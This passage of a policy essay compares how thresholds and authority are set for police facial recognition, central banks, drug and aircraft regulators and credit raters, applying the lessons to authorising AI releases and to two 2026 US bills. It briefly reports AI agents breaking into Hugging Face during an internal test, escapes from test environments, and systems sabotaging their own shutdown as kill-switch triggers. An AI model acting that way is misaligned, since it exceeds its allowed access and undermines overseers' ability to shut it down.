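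| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, the false-match rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones. The strictest setting therefore made the groups equal in false matches but not in how often the software found people who were in the database, and no measurement can show which kind of equality matters more.

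The people at risk are those already in the database, because a false match can turn one of them into a suspect. The laboratory also calculated what would happen if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. Black women accounted for about 1 per cent of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9 per cent of the false top matches. The laboratory cautioned that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance between groups more than the software.

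### Who relaxed the setting

The police tried a stricter threshold and then dropped it, according to internal National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the NPCC, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was withdrawn the following month. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500.

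A police officer probably reversed the order, though Wilding and Boffey do not name the person. The policing minister, Jones (2026), explains in *Police*, a written answer to MPs, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. In another answer, Jones told MPs that draft findings of bias reached the Home Office in March 2024 but that ministers first heard of them that October. The police dropped the stricter setting at about that time, and there is no sign that anyone asked ministers to approve the change. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025 and called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

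The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the police's setting. The Home Office did disclose that, at that setting, the software found over 99 per cent of true matches in the laboratory's tests. This suggests a setting of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The rate of false matches in real searches may also be higher than in the table, because the real database is about a hundred times larger and so more likely to contain a lookalike.

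Part of the argument over the threshold is factual. In the laboratory, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 in 100 true matches, but in real use it eliminated three-quarters of leads. Most of the lost leads may have been false, which would favour the stricter setting. Or blurred street pictures may get low scores even when the match is right, which would support the police. The laboratory's pictures were generally good, and its researchers warned that forces might have to tune the threshold for poorer ones. Nobody seems to have published the figures that would show how far each explanation is right, but a competent expert could collect them.

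The rest of the decision is a choice of values. By the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the database. It also produces false matches in 87 more of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database. A chief constable knows better than any minister how losing a lead affects a burglary investigation, but has no special knowledge of how many innocent people should come under suspicion to find one burglar, or of whether it matters that so many of them are Black women.

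The harm from a false match depends on how well the checks work, and the police had been judging that for themselves. They can argue that the harm is small because a match is only a lead. A trained operator and an investigator must both check it, and officers must find other evidence before they act. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, reports that police inspectors found a year later that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that officers had relied on matches too heavily in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that photographs the police should have deleted were still in use, so some people who should not be in the database risk false suspicion.

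Elected officials could have chosen a setting but have not. The Home Office received the laboratory's final report in April 2025. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether the police had to use settings without significant bias, and what limit applied. Jones had already told MPs in February that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live cameras. The government has responded by buying different software, which forces can adopt from 2027. If the new software makes far fewer errors of both kinds, the choice of setting will matter less, and that would be a success for the technical approach.

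Rudner's problem still applies to the new software. In March Jones described it as usable "at settings with no statistically significant bias". By November the Home Office was calling it "without bias", which is a different claim. In the laboratory's test of the old software, the gap at 0.85 between 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women was not statistically significant. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. The laboratory used the conventional 5 per cent standard of significance and noted that a stricter one would raise fewer false alarms about bias but overlook more of it. Measuring bias therefore requires a value judgement about which error is worse.

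### Writing the limit in advance

Parliament could put one row of that table into law, but the statute would have to fix the error rates, and the groups they apply to, rather than the threshold. Scores from different software are not comparable, so a threshold of 0.85 would no longer guarantee the same error rates once the police changed supplier.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues doubt that legislation should be so specific. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, they argue that any closed list of technologies or circumstances would need revision soon after it became law. They would write tests such as necessity, proportionality and scientific validity into the statute and have an independent regulator approve high-risk uses beforehand. Such tests would suit new inventions better than a list would. But deciding whether a use is proportionate means deciding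 how much harm to accept for how much benefit, so a legislature that requires proportionality without defining it leaves that value judgement to the regulator.

The thresholds that AI companies use have the same weakness. In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In Anthropic's policy of the same year, the test is whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make such weapons. Even if a legislature copied either threshold into a statute, somebody would still have to decide what counts as meaningful or significant.

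When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide which safeguards to apply. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them. That was probably sensible, but it did not follow from the trial alone. It also depended on Anthropic's choice to require proof of safety, as in the first row of the release example. A company under more commercial pressure could have concluded from the same scores that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary.

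Legislators have put some numerical thresholds into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines how large a harm must be with the same figures as OpenAI's newer framework, 50 people and $1 billion. On likelihood, however, the Act requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", which could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. Laws and proposals also set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, commonly 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with the training records can check that figure, but it is only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation.

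To set a limit on likelihood, a legislature would need evaluators who can estimate the chance of harm from a test score. They would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will fail, how much difference its help will make, and how often the rest of the attack will succeed. Suppose the highest plausible value for each estimate is three times the lowest. Multiplying the four gives a range whose highest value is 81 times its lowest. In the release example, a range spanning a factor of ten was already too wide to settle the decision.

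Nguyen and colleagues found weaknesses in existing tests, so evaluation science in 2026 is far from closing that gap. The NSA's threshold under the June executive order may be precise, but it relies on classified benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it measures danger or only ability.

Narrower measures are feasible. For example, a statute could require a model's safeguards to withstand attack by independent experts for a fixed number of hours, which officials would choose. This would measure only one of the four quantities, how hard the safeguards are to break. Developers would also learn to pass the test, so someone would have to keep changing it.

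The dispute would mostly end if separate teams of evaluators could estimate the chance of serious harm from the same model and get answers within about a factor of two of each other. Officials could then set a limit on that chance, as a government sets an inflation target, and experts could apply it without substituting their own tolerance for risk. Aviation can work this way because engineers have records of part failures, often harmless ones, and can use them to calculate how rarely a whole aircraft should fail. AI has few such records, although incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could supply some if developers had to report them in a common form. Until evaluators' estimates agree this closely, a legislature cannot set a meaningful limit on the chance of catastrophe. It can still decide who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, since that choice does not depend on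 measurement.

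## Does insulation from politics lead to better decisions?

Someone has to apply whatever limit or burden of proof a legislature chooses, often while a president or a company wants a particular answer. Supporters of independence claim that this person will judge better if politicians cannot interfere. Nobody can yet test that claim on AI regulators, but economists have been testing it on central banks for more than thirty years. They can do this because countries have changed their central bank laws at different times and nearly all of them publish an inflation rate.

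### Central bank independence and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries. They scored each central bank on its independence from government, including who appointed its governor and whether it had to finance government deficits. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which were near the bottom. Independence seemed to make little difference to growth or unemployment.

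Sixteen countries are a small sample, and journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, analysed 59 studies together and found significant publication bias, but a genuine effect on inflation remained.

Davide Romelli, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, has since built an index of central bank independence by coding the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It records 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it, so researchers can compare a country before and after a reform instead of comparing different countries. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) estimates that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter lowers annual inflation in the long run by about 3.7 percentage points in a rich country and 10.3 in a developing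 one. The fall takes time, probably because people need to see the bank keep its word before they believe it.

Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, got a very different answer. They estimated what inflation would have been in 2010 if 60 countries had all had independent central banks from 1998 to 2008, and if none had. In their main analysis, independence raised inflation by 0.01 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.48 to 1.50). Independence could still be useful, because the interval includes a fall of almost a point and a half, inflation was already fairly low in those years, and eleven years may be too short for a slow effect to appear. But the result shows that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method and the period.

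### Posen's objection

Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that central banks are most independent where the financial industry dislikes inflation and has the political strength to defend a bank that fights it. On this account, the industry's opposition to inflation produces both the independence and the low inflation, and a law granting independence achieves little without that support.

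Posen built an index of that opposition from four features of each country. It was higher if banks could also sell securities or insurance, if someone other than the central bank supervised them, if the country was federal, and if its legislature had few parties. Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, the index predicted both central bank independence and low inflation. Once Posen controlled for the index, independence no longer predicted inflation.

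Others extend the objection from bankers to whole societies, arguing that Germany's low inflation owed as much to voters who feared a repeat of the 1923 hyperinflation as to the law protecting the Bundesbank. Joachim Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, accepts that society's wishes matter but concludes from later research that independence still lowers inflation, though often by less than early studies suggested. Nagel is the president of the Bundesbank and so has an interest in the answer, but most of the studies he cites support him.

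Posen's test is weak because it uses only 68 observations, and his index is so closely related to independence that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. The index also describes how banking and politics are organised, not what bankers wanted. His practical point, that central banks had a rich, well-organised industry on the side of strictness, is harder to dismiss. It is bad news for an AI regulator, because the best-organised industry in AI is the developers, who usually want their models approved. Banks and hospitals that fear hacking might support a strict regulator, but they also want the models to defend themselves.

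Politicians can also get round an independent body. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that central bank reforms reduced inflation only in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians under weak constraints could presumably ignore the reform, while countries with strong constraints needed it less. Where the reforms worked, government spending tended to rise afterwards, which suggests that politicians were buying support in another way. A president who could not overrule an AI regulator might similarly turn to export controls or government contracts.

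### Nixon's meetings with Arthur Burns

Studying political pressure within one country avoids part of Posen's objection, because the law and the banking system change slowly while pressure can change in a month. Thomas Drechsel went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 for *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2026) and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

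A president in a recession may meet the Federal Reserve's chairman just to get advice, so a meeting is not always evidence of pressure. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Nixon and the chairman, Arthur Burns, had 17 contacts in each of two successive quarters. Drechsel then used a statistical model of the economy to identify similar shocks in other years, in which contacts increased, interest rates fell and prices rose.

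He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade. Output does not increase and unemployment does not fall, so even the president gets little from it. He found similar results when he added evidence about Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s.

Drechsel defines a pressure shock as one that raises prices, so the finding that prices rise follows partly from the definition. But the definition does not require the increase to be so large or lasting, or rule out an economic boom. The study still relies heavily on one president and one chairman, and it misses pressure through other channels, such as speeches or Congress.

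Burns, a friend of Nixon's, reportedly gave in even though the law protected him from dismissal. Research on other countries also suggests that legal protection is not enough. Nagel describes an early study of developing countries in which the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation but the wording of the law did not, although some governors may have lost their jobs because inflation was high. He also cites newer work finding that political appointments had weakened the link between legal independence and low inflation. A fixed term for the head of an AI agency would therefore protect its decisions only if the president appointed someone willing to use that protection.

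Political pressure can also do damage when the bank resists it. Nagel cites a study by two Bundesbank economists of how markets have reacted to President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve since 2025. When pressure increased, investors sold shares and dollars and bought gold, but did not expect more inflation. They seem to have worried about American institutions in general.

Low inflation is only one mark of a good decision. Posen notes that bringing inflation down eliminates as many jobs under an independent central bank as under a dependent one, and possibly more. Someone who cares more about those jobs than about prices could look at the same figures and prefer to leave the decision to politicians.

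### A health secretary overrules the FDA

Approving a drug is more like authorising an AI release than setting interest rates is, because an agency must approve or reject a particular product. The US drug regulator, the FDA, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary is a member of the president's cabinet.

In 2011, women aged 17 and over could buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive pill, without a prescription. Its manufacturer, Teva, asked the FDA to remove the age limit. The agency's scientists and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, supported removing it. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011), Hamburg wrote that adolescents could use the pill properly without help from a health professional. But the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had ordered her that morning to refuse the application.

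Sebelius's reason was that Teva's studies had no data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant. About a tenth of American girls have their first period by age 11.1. President Obama supported her, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old should not be able to buy such a drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

In *Memorandum & Order* (2013), federal judge Edward Korman ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. He called Sebelius's intervention unprecedented and found that it had forced the agency to abandon its normal policies. He wrote that the pill would be among the safest drugs on open sale and that very few 11-year-olds would use it. In a second ruling a month later, he described her action as "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency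 Contraception*, the government dropped its appeal in July 2013, after Korman had approved an FDA proposal to allow open sale.

The scientists made the better decision by the standard in the statute, which was only whether people could use the drug safely and effectively on their own. Many people who supported Sebelius probably cared instead about whether a 13-year-old should be able to buy it without an adult knowing. That is a reasonable question for an elected government, but Sebelius presented her refusal as a judgement about missing data. If the administration had asked Congress to change the standard, voters could have seen what they were being asked to accept.

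The case also suggests that open orders do less harm than quiet ones. Korman needed a long record of evidence to rule in 2009 that the Bush White House had influenced an earlier FDA decision on the drug through the commissioner's office. In 2011, Hamburg publicly stated within hours who had made the decision and what the scientists had advised. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that she also accepted that Congress had given the secretary the final authority.

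### Pressure over COVID-19 treatments and vaccines

In March 2020, after President Trump promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the FDA authorised it for emergency use in some hospital patients with COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after a large trial found no benefit. In August Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of holding up treatments. The next day the agency authorised blood plasma from people who had recovered. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. The data suggested about 5, and came from a study with no untreated group for comparison. Hahn accepted criticism of his claim a day later.

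The FDA resisted White House pressure on its most important decision, when to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine. Its scientists wanted a median of two months' follow-up after trial volunteers' last dose, which made authorisation before the November 2020 election very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance containing this requirement, so the FDA published the requirement in its papers for an advisory meeting. The White House then cleared the guidance, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. In 2022 the Democratic-controlled House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded that the White House had repeatedly pressed the agency over both treatments and vaccines.

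The president could have fired Hahn at any time, so formal independence does not explain why the vaccine standard survived. Publishing the standard probably helped, as did a promise by nine drug companies not to seek approval before they had good evidence. An AI evaluator could gain similar protection by publishing the pass marks for its tests before it sees a model.

The pressure seems to have damaged trust even where it failed. In a September 2020 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 62 per cent of Americans worried that the administration would push the FDA into approving a vaccine too early. Sarah Kreps and colleagues (2020) asked 1,971 adults to choose between imaginary vaccines. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose one endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention than one endorsed by Trump. Scott Bokemper and colleagues (2021) told some participants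 that approval would come a week before the election and others a week after. Those who heard the earlier date thought the vaccine less safe and were less willing to take it. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, increased confidence among supporters of both parties.

These experiments used hypothetical vaccines and one unusually divisive president, so they are weak evidence about politicians in general. But they suggest that people use the timing of a decision to guess the motives behind it. If the White House approved an AI model just before an election, or just after the developer had made a large donation, it could expect the same suspicion however good the test results were.

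Insulated experts have a bias towards caution. The public blames a drug regulator far more often for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one while patients die. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States did, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day. Because supplies were limited, the delay probably caused only a small fraction of those deaths, but Trump's complaint about slowness had some basis. Staff at an AI agency who feared blame for a disaster might likewise keep defensive tools from hospitals for too long.

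### Boeing's own staff certify the 737 MAX

Insulating a regulator from politicians does not help if it remains close to the industry it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

The 737 MAX had new software that relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, but several FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Faulty sensor readings set off the software in both crashes.

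Official inquiries agreed that the FAA had understood the software poorly but disagreed about delegation. In 2019 a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions found that the agency had not been involved enough to assess the software independently. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the US transport secretary defended the delegation system and found that the FAA had followed its procedures. That September the Democratic majority on the House transport committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing. It found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. The House committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of employees doing certification work reported undue pressure.

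Delegation was partly the choice of elected officials. Congress had encouraged it for years and passed a law extending it in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. Boeing therefore exerted influence through politicians as well as by bypassing them, and the case does not show that more political control would have prevented the crashes. In December 2020 Congress reversed course and gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf.

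The period between the crashes is the most relevant to AI. After the first crash, FAA analysts calculated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but kept the planes flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China and the European Union then grounded the MAX, while the FAA announced on 12 March 2019 that it saw no basis for doing so. President Trump announced the American grounding the next day. The FAA attributed its change of mind to new evidence linking the crashes, but it was the last major regulator to act.

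AI evaluators depend on developers at least as heavily. The 737 MAX case suggests they should ask in particular about late changes, since the developer may release a different version from the one the specialists approved.

### Bond issuers pay for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which were paid mainly by bond issuers, were even further from political control. Investors, banks and regulators relied on their ratings to judge how likely a bond was to default, but a 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the content of ratings or the methods behind them.

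From 2000 to 2007 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. It called the three big rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and blamed flawed models, a drive for market share and pressure from the firms that paid them. The commission split largely on party lines, but three of its four dissenters also listed failures in credit rating among the causes.

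The crisis alone cannot show how much the fees mattered, because many people with no fees at stake also misjudged house prices. The 1970s provide cleaner evidence, because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two firms' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers, and then Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match.

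The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the September accord may find it even harder than rating agencies to be strict, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client would hurt an auditor badly. But a downturn could take years to expose a bad rating, while an AI auditor might be embarrassed within days if users broke a model's safeguards.

### How soon a mistake shows

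That difference in timing limits what any of these cases can say about AI.

| Decision | How a mistake shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Set interest rates too low | Monthly inflation figures, after a delay | Yes, usually at the cost of jobs |
| Refuse a useful drug | Rarely, since patients do not know what they missed | Yes, for future patients |
| Approve an unsafe aircraft | A crash, perhaps years later | Regulators can ground the rest within days |
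| Overrate a bond | Defaults, often in the next downturn | A downgrade comes too late for those who bought |
| Release a dangerous model on the developer's own computers | Incidents, if someone traces them to the model | The developer can cut off access, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Release a dangerous open-weight model | The same | No |

Even central banks have to wait to see the full effect of their decisions. Baumann and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies in which prices took 29 months on average to respond fully to a change in interest rates. But the effects do become visible, and a bank that has erred can try again. This makes independence safer for central banks than for an AI agency, because a bad governor does limited damage before everyone can see the results. Elected control is also safer when results are visible, since voters cannot punish a mistake they never learn about.

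The cases apply better to AI as evidence of how people behave under pressure. A friendly president, a paying client or a manufacturer with a deadline can shift an expert's decision without any change in the law. There is no obvious reason AI specialists would be immune. The evidence from these industries cannot establish how often they would give way, or whether political appointees would do worse.

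### Forecasts before each release

Evidence could come from AI deployments themselves if everyone who might authorise a model had to write down what they expected to happen. Before each release, the developer's safety team, a government testing centre and a panel of political appointees would each estimate the probability of the same events, such as outsiders breaking the model's main safeguards within 30 days, or criminals using it within a year in an attack that causes more than $100 million of damage. Someone outside all three groups would publish the forecasts and later count the incidents.

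The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose outsiders break the safeguards of six models out of ten. A team that gave each model a 60 per cent chance of being broken scores 0.24, and a team that gave each one 20 per cent scores 0.40. The second team was too optimistic, and after enough releases it could not blame its worse score on bad luck.

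The method works badly for catastrophes. Being 95 per cent confident that the chance of a disaster is below 1 per cent per release requires about 300 releases without one. At the rate Frazier and Rozenshtein cited in May, six models in three months, that would take more than twelve years. Ruling out a chance of one in a thousand would take ten times as long, and the models would have changed completely by then. Forecasts would therefore have to focus on smaller, more common failures, such as broken safeguards or escapes from test environments. Skill at predicting those may not carry over to disasters, but an authoriser who predicts them badly should not inspire much confidence.

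Refusals are also hard to assess, because a model that nobody releases causes no incidents, so an over-cautious authoriser would never find out that it had been wrong. Having every group forecast every model would help, since a model that one country refuses may go on sale in another, or a year later with the same abilities. Some models could also go to a small group of customers first, so that forecasters could learn something before the wider release.

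Forecast accuracy alone would not show which group best resists pressure. To test that, the three groups would have to record their forecasts and recommendations before they talked to ministers or company executives, and again at the final decision. If political appointees changed their minds after calls from a developer much more often than agency staff did, and the changes made their forecasts worse, that would be strong evidence for insulation. If agency staff changed their minds just as often, the case for giving them fixed terms would be weaker. Ideally, a lottery would decide which group had the final say on each borderline model, since otherwise the hardest cases might all go to one group.

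The test would also need a log of who contacted the authorisers and when. Drechsel could measure pressure on the Federal Reserve only because White House staff kept a minute-by-minute diary of the president's day. No equivalent public record seems to exist for the calls between officials and AI companies in 2026.

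## Dividing the decision between legislature, experts and executive

Nixon suffered little for pressuring Arthur Burns because voters could not see him do it. One remedy is to let politicians lawfully overrule experts, but only in public. The legislature would decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts would judge whether a particular system is within that limit. An elected official who disagreed with the experts could overrule them by signing a public order.

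Under this mixed arrangement, people whom voters can remove set the limit, for the reasons Dahl gives about values, and somebody else applies it, because of Kydland and Prescott's argument about broken promises. An official can still make an exception, but has to defend it under their own name, with the experts' contrary finding on the record.

The experts' power depends largely on how much political damage a politician would suffer for overruling them. They are only advisers if the politician would suffer none, and guardians in Dahl's sense if no politician could survive doing it.

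### Override clauses in three central bank laws

When Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, it kept a way to take that control back. *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), part of the Bank of England Act, lets the Treasury give the Bank directions if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. While such an order is in force, the Bank's usual monetary policy objective does not apply, so nobody can blame the Bank for missing the inflation target. In ordinary times, the government can also express its views through a Treasury observer, who may attend the rate-setting committee and speak but not vote, according to the Bank's account of the Act.

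Canada's clause came out of a crisis in 1961, when the government wanted looser monetary policy than the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, would give it. Ministers had no power to direct him, so they tried to pass a law removing him. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. A 1967 law gave the finance minister the power to issue directives, on the understanding that a governor who could not accept one would resign.

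Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act lets the government overrule the central bank. Parliament kept this power when it reorganised the bank in 2024, although a review had recommended repealing it. The section's long-standing procedure includes an unusual requirement that a government overruling the bank tell it that the government accepts responsibility for the policy.

| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
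|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the bank | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The government, if the treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree | The finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor |
| What the government must disclose | The order, to Parliament | The order, its own statement and the board's statement, to Parliament within 15 sitting days | The directive, in the official gazette at once and to Parliament within 15 days |
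| How long it lasts | 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve it | No fixed limit | The period stated in the directive |
| Known uses | None | None | None |

Nobody seems to have used any of these powers, and it is hard to tell why. The consequences of using them may be serious enough to deter governments from interfering, or governments may get what they want in private because the bank knows the power exists and gives way. An override clause therefore works properly only if it also prevents private pressure, or at least makes it riskier than using the override publicly.

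The Australian clause is the best template for AI because it puts both sides' reasons before Parliament. Britain's clause requires extreme circumstances, which a dispute about one AI model would rarely involve. None of the three clauses deals with irreversible decisions, such as releasing an open-weight model. An order to release a model should therefore take effect only after a delay, while an order to hold one back can take effect at once.

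### Clear mandates, reasons and hard look review

An override matters only if the experts had a real mandate. American administrative law, the body of rules that governs federal agencies, has many lessons on how to write one. Caputo (2025) uses it in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* to work out when people should hand governance decisions to AI systems. The comparison works because agencies know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them, and may want different things. The same is true of the human experts who would judge AI models, and administrative law was designed with human experts in mind.

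Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a decision of great importance. An agency that claimed power over AI releases under an old, vaguely worded statute could therefore easily lose in court, especially since the Supreme Court in 2024 stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Caputo suggests that an AI could do the technical work of proposing a risk threshold, which an accountable human would then accept or reject. The mixed arrangement similarly divides the work between experts and politicians.

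Agencies must also give their true reasons when they decide, and courts will not accept reasons supplied later. Under *hard look review*, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives. For example, in 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the judges could identify without engineering expertise.

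But in hard look review, courts test an agency's reasoning, not the accuracy of its conclusions. If evaluators report a range wide enough to support either decision, an agency could write a credible explanation for either, and a court might uphold it. Judges can enforce a burden of proof that the legislature has chosen, but they have no good basis for choosing one themselves.

Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments before adopting it. Caputo values this process because affected people know things that officials don't. Hospital security staff, for instance, could explain how long they need to install fixes. The process would suit setting the general pass mark for a safeguard test, but it would take far too long for a decision on a single release.

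The Fable shutdown in June is an example of a decision made without these protections. The Commerce Department used an export control statute that exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on procedure and court review, and the letter to Anthropic did not have to explain the danger in any detail.

### What the two bills in Congress would allow

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would write such powers into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, treats catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It therefore sets the threshold for catastrophic harm but leaves someone else to weigh a model's benefits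 against possible deaths.

Much of that work would fall to *independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects this market to attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, and to adapt as the technology changes. The objection based on credit-rating agencies applies here, since developers could choose among verifiers. The bill tries to address this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

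Developers could release a model without permission, and the government would have to issue an emergency order to stop them. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. Orders could cover training and internal use, so they could address dangers like the Hugging Face break-in.

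The bill's wording gives the secretary more freedom than it appears to. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". Under a literal reading, a risk could be imminent because it exists today, even if the harm is years away. The secretary must include a technical assessment with a final finding only if the department has published methods for such assessments, so a secretary who published no methods would not have to include one.

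The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require operators of the most expensive commercial AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step, but only after an incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths. A bad test result would not be enough to justify an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that incidents during structured testing do not count either, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

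The Kill Switch bill calls for officials to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version. These would have helped the businesses that lost Fable overnight.

Each bill has a safeguard that the other lacks. A shutdown order under the Kill Switch bill has no expiry date, but the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court immediately. Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but a court could not normally review a provisional order until the final order was issued, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Fable shutdown lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 restriction 13, so each could have ended before any judge reviewed the evidence for it. Congress, however, would have received the basis for the Fable order by 15 June, three days before four of its members wrote to ask for an explanation.

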